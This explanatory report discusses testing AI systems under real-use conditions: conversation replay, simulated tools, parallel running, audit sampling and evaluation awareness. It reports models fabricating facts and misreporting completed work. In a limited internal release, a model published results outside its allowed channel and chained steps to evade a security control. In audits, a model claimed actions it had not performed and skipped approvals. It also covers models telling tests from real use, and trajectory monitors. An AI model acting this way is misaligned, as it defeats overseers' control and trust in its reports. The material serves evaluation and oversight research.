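Company records cover far more work than a trial can. In a May report on a survey of AI users, METR (2026) calls such observational evidence cheap and broad but often hard to interpret, because people choose when to use AI.

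*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The study compares how developers' output changed after they started using AI with how it changed over the same period for colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

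Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. Some of the increase came from company-wide trends, so the researchers' main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools.

The number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the number of pull requests, and review changed a great deal:

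| Share of pull requests | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

But the common signs of poor quality hardly changed. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

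This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is weaker evidence about subtle errors, because developers undo a change only after someone notices a problem. Suppose 2% of changes contain a serious fault and people notice half of the faults, so they undo 1% of all changes. If the share with faults doubled to 4% and people noticed only a quarter, they would still undo 1%.

Faults that get past a less careful review may still be noticed quickly. If the code crashes, customers will complain and developers will undo the change. This is why He and colleagues treated complaints and undone changes as more informative than the merge rate. But nobody may ever complain about a report that is off by $300. The researchers acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The study also didn't measure whether the AI reviewers caught more or fewer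 faults than the people they partly replaced.

Human review is also limited in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in projects from 224 organizations, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for those with traces was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, so a small number of prolific contributors may explain it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI closed without any explicit review. Evaluators who assume that users will catch an agent's mistakes need to check whether users review its work.

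### Replaying real conversations

Deployment-condition testing means testing a system with the users, data, tools and length of run it will meet in real use. One method replays past conversations with a new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Draw a random sample of messages that users sent to the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
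2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Count how often each known kind occurs, using a fixed LLM judge. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The sample contains ordinary requests in roughly their real proportions, so evaluators don't have to guess what users will ask. Most safety tests instead use prompts chosen because they were likely to cause trouble. These prompts are useful for finding rare dangers, but they are a poor way to estimate how often a problem will occur.

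OpenAI applied the method to four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior before looking at the results. They had improved the method after the model's release, so these were not strictly forecasts made in advance. The table shows five kinds, as rates per 100,000 responses:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
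|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Misreporting completed work | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| False statements about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Presenting a calculation as a web search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The forecasts predicted the threefold increase in false statements about tools almost exactly. They implied that fabricated facts would fall to half the previous model's rate, but the rate rose by a fifth. The largest error was for calculations presented as web searches, which were 21 times as common as forecast.

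Across all 20 kinds, the replay method did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. But where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay forecast was closer than that assumption in 8 of 11 cases. In tests of prohibited content across three releases, the replay method correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes, compared with 7 for OpenAI's collection of difficult prompts.

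Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 to find out why some forecasts failed. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any remaining gap had to come from differences between the replay software and the live product. These differences caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI says it has since fixed what it suspects was the main cause.

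A close forecast doesn't prove that the judge counted every error, because the same LLM judge produced both the forecast and the later measurement. If it missed half of the fabricated facts each time, the two figures would still agree. Replay also generates only one response per conversation, so it can show that a model is more likely to pick the wrong Harlow company, but not what the model would do over the next 30 steps.

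### Replaying work with tools

Agents are harder to replay because their tools act on things outside the conversation. If a new model reruns last month's bookkeeping with access to the real bank account, it can make real payments. Without that access, something else has to supply the bank's replies.

Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex, the company's coding agent. The imitating model could consult the original record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool replies, and read-only live services. GPT-5.4 then tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce, when it had all of them.

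That is strong evidence that the simulations looked realistic to GPT-5.4, but it doesn't guarantee that the imitated replies were correct. A simulated bank that returns a plausible but wrong balance could cause an error that would never occur in real use, or hide one that would.

### Running beside the accountant

A company can also run an agent alongside its current process without acting on the agent's output. The importer's accountant keeps the books as usual while the agent records the same invoices in a separate copy of the ledger. At the end of the month, someone compares the two ledgers and investigates every difference.

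Suppose the ledgers agree on 190 of 200 invoices. A second accountant examines the other 10 and finds that the agent was wrong on 7 and the first accountant on 3. The agent's error rate is then at least 3.5%, and the first accountant's is at least 1.5%. Both figures are minimums because the agent and the accountant may have made the same mistake on some of the 190. The importer also learns how well the present arrangement works, which a benchmark rarely measures.

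The importer also has to decide what the agent sees each morning. Giving it the accountant's corrected ledger would hide compounding failures, as a test with checkpoints does. If the agent keeps its own ledger all month, its mistakes can spread, but the ledger will match the real business less and less. The false payment to Harlow Supplies never reaches the bank statement, and Harlow Supply never calls to ask for its money. The agent therefore misses some clues that would have helped it recover.

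Parallel running protects the importer from the agent's mistakes, but it saves no labor while it lasts. It also can't test what happens once the accountant only approves entries, because people may examine entries less closely when checking an agent's work than when doing the work themselves.

### A limited release that found new failures

After parallel running, a company can let a few people use the system for real work, watch it closely and stop if something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal release of this kind, for a model designed to work unattended for very long periods.

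In internal use, the model did things that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed. Earlier models tended to stop and return to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, it published results outside the company although its instructions limited it to an internal channel. In another, it took a series of steps that could each look acceptable but together evaded a security control.

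OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped them stay within their limits for longer. An agent that forgets the importer's rule about new suppliers partway through the month has the same weakness. OpenAI then gave users a better view of the agent's actions and added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory, instead of one action at a time, and can pause the work.

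Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In July, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access.

The case shows that a test suite designed for shorter work can miss failures that appear in longer work. OpenAI doesn't say how many sessions the model ran or how many incidents there were, so the failure rate is unknown. The replays are also imperfect evidence that the safeguards work, since a model may not attempt the same thing twice. And the model's actions were conspicuous enough that a monitor or an alert employee might notice them. Using an outdated exchange rate breaks no security rule, so that error could go unnoticed through months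 of limited release unless someone also checked the finished work.

### Checking a sample of live work

Experts can do that checking on a sample of finished work, but a random sample may include few of the riskiest cases. The importer could check a larger share of the risky invoices, then adjust the results for the uneven sampling.

Suppose 20 of the month's 200 invoices involve foreign currencies or new suppliers. The accountant checks all 20 and finds 3 errors, then checks 18 of the remaining 180 at random and finds 1. Each of those 18 represents ten invoices, so the estimated total is

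3 + (1 × 10) = 13 errors,

or 6.5% of the month's invoices. Counting 4 errors in 38 checks would give a misleading 10.5%.

Williams and colleagues suggest the same approach for rare failures in replayed conversations. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of a million. Evaluators could improve the odds by choosing more of the kinds of conversation likely to trigger it, provided they know which kinds those are.

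### Errors that nobody noticed

Live work has no answer key, so an expert audit counts only the errors the expert finds. Evaluators can estimate what the expert missed by having two people check the same work separately. Suppose one accountant finds 12 errors, a second finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The second accountant caught 8 of the first one's 12, or two thirds. If the second caught two thirds of all the errors, there were

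12 × 10 / 8 = 15

in total. The two lists contain 14 different errors, so about one escaped both accountants.

This calculation assumes that an error one accountant misses is no harder than average for the other to find. Subtle errors break that assumption, because a mistake that looks correct to one person will probably look correct to another. The true number of missed errors is therefore probably higher than the estimate.

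Another option is to plant known mistakes in the sample, without telling the reviewer which they are, and remove them before anyone acts on the ledger. If the reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted mistakes, or 60%, and also finds 9 real ones, there were probably about 15 real mistakes. This estimate depends on how closely the planted mistakes resemble the real ones. Typing errors would be much easier to spot than a bill wrongly filed under Harlow Supplies.

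Some mistakes also become visible only later. A supplier who hasn't been paid will eventually complain, so if the importer repeats the audit after three months, it may find errors that nobody could see at first. This works for errors that hurt someone who is paying attention, but an overpayment to a supplier might never be discovered.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes two ways to measure it. Unprompted awareness means that the model mentions being in a test without being asked, and prompted awareness means that it can distinguish tests from real use when asked. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and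 Deployment Scaffolds*, treat unprompted awareness as a lower bound on evaluation awareness, since a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, and prompted awareness as closer to an upper bound.

Ordinary tests are easy to recognize. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as tests or real use, it correctly labeled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of conventional tests. It also labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, so replay looked almost exactly like real use. The mislabeled real conversations often involved a user trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

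*EvalDetectBench* (2026) finds that 12 models all distinguish tests from real use better than chance. Given one test and one real conversation, each of the four open-source models would rate the test as more test-like about four times in five (scores of 0.78 to 0.81).

Making artificial tests more realistic helps only partly. Ahlqvist and colleagues studied audits in which one language model plays the user and the surrounding computer system while another model does the work. They had the first model draft each message several times, using feedback from a copy of the tested model on how to make it more like real use. Then they showed the tested model one audit and one real conversation and asked which was more realistic. If the model couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the audit half the time:

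| Tested model | Ordinary audit chosen | More realistic audit chosen |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

Running the model in a real coding product's harness also helped, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still chose the audit only about 3% of the time in coding tests. A simulated company may have tidy files and a suspiciously dramatic problem, and realistic messages can't remove every such clue. The realistic audits also tended to drift from what the evaluator wanted to test.

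A model's awareness that it is being tested matters most when the test measures whether the model chooses to follow rules. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. *The Evaluation Differential* describes training that reduced covert misbehavior but also made models more aware of their situation, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from recognizing the tests.

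Recognizing a test affects a model's honest mistakes less than its deliberate choices. A model that recognizes a bookkeeping test can't use that fact to read a smudged invoice, though it might check its work more carefully. Misreporting falls between a mistake and a choice. In the realistic audits, Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it hadn't performed and skipped required approvals during long tasks. Ahlqvist and colleagues note that the shorter, ordinary audits gave it fewer opportunities to do either, so the increase may reflect the length of the tasks as much as their realism.

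### Privacy and harm to users

Realistic testing uses real people's data. According to OpenAI, its replays include only ChatGPT users who allow the company to use their data, and software removes identifying information first. Williams and colleagues also left out temporary chats, business accounts, programs that connect to the models directly, and conversations with attached files. Some of these exclusions protect users and others are purely technical, but together they remove most work that resembles the importer's. A business customer who uploads 200 invoices would have been excluded both for the business account and for the attached files.

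Limited releases raise a more serious objection because they expose the first users to the system's failures. Replay and parallel running avoid this because nobody acts on the output, so a company can use them to find common failures before it exposes anyone to the rare ones. In a limited release, it can start with work that is easy to undo. The importer might let the agent post ledger entries for a few months before allowing it to send payments. This makes early mistakes easier to correct, but it leaves the riskiest action with the shortest track record.

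### Can outsiders check the results?

Much of the evidence in this area comes from companies that sell the systems or from private data. In one study, He and colleagues published their analysis code but can't share the company records they analyzed, and only OpenAI can rerun its replays of recent ChatGPT conversations. Williams and colleagues propose that developers publish their forecasts before each release, but outsiders would still depend on the developers for the results.

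*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) discusses using public conversations instead of private ones. Williams and colleagues tested this with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to release. Forecasts from 100,000 WildChat conversations per model were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would misbehave more often, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. This accuracy is useful for spotting large differences between models but too low to certify that a model is safe. Because WildChat contains only chats, it also provides little evidence about agents that use tools for hours.

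Outsiders can also collect their own records. The AI Security Institute used its staff's everyday work with Claude Code as the standard for judging how realistic its tests were. The importer could do something similar with last year's invoices and the ledger that an accountant has already corrected. Those invoices are unlikely to be in a new model's training data, which might include public benchmark questions.
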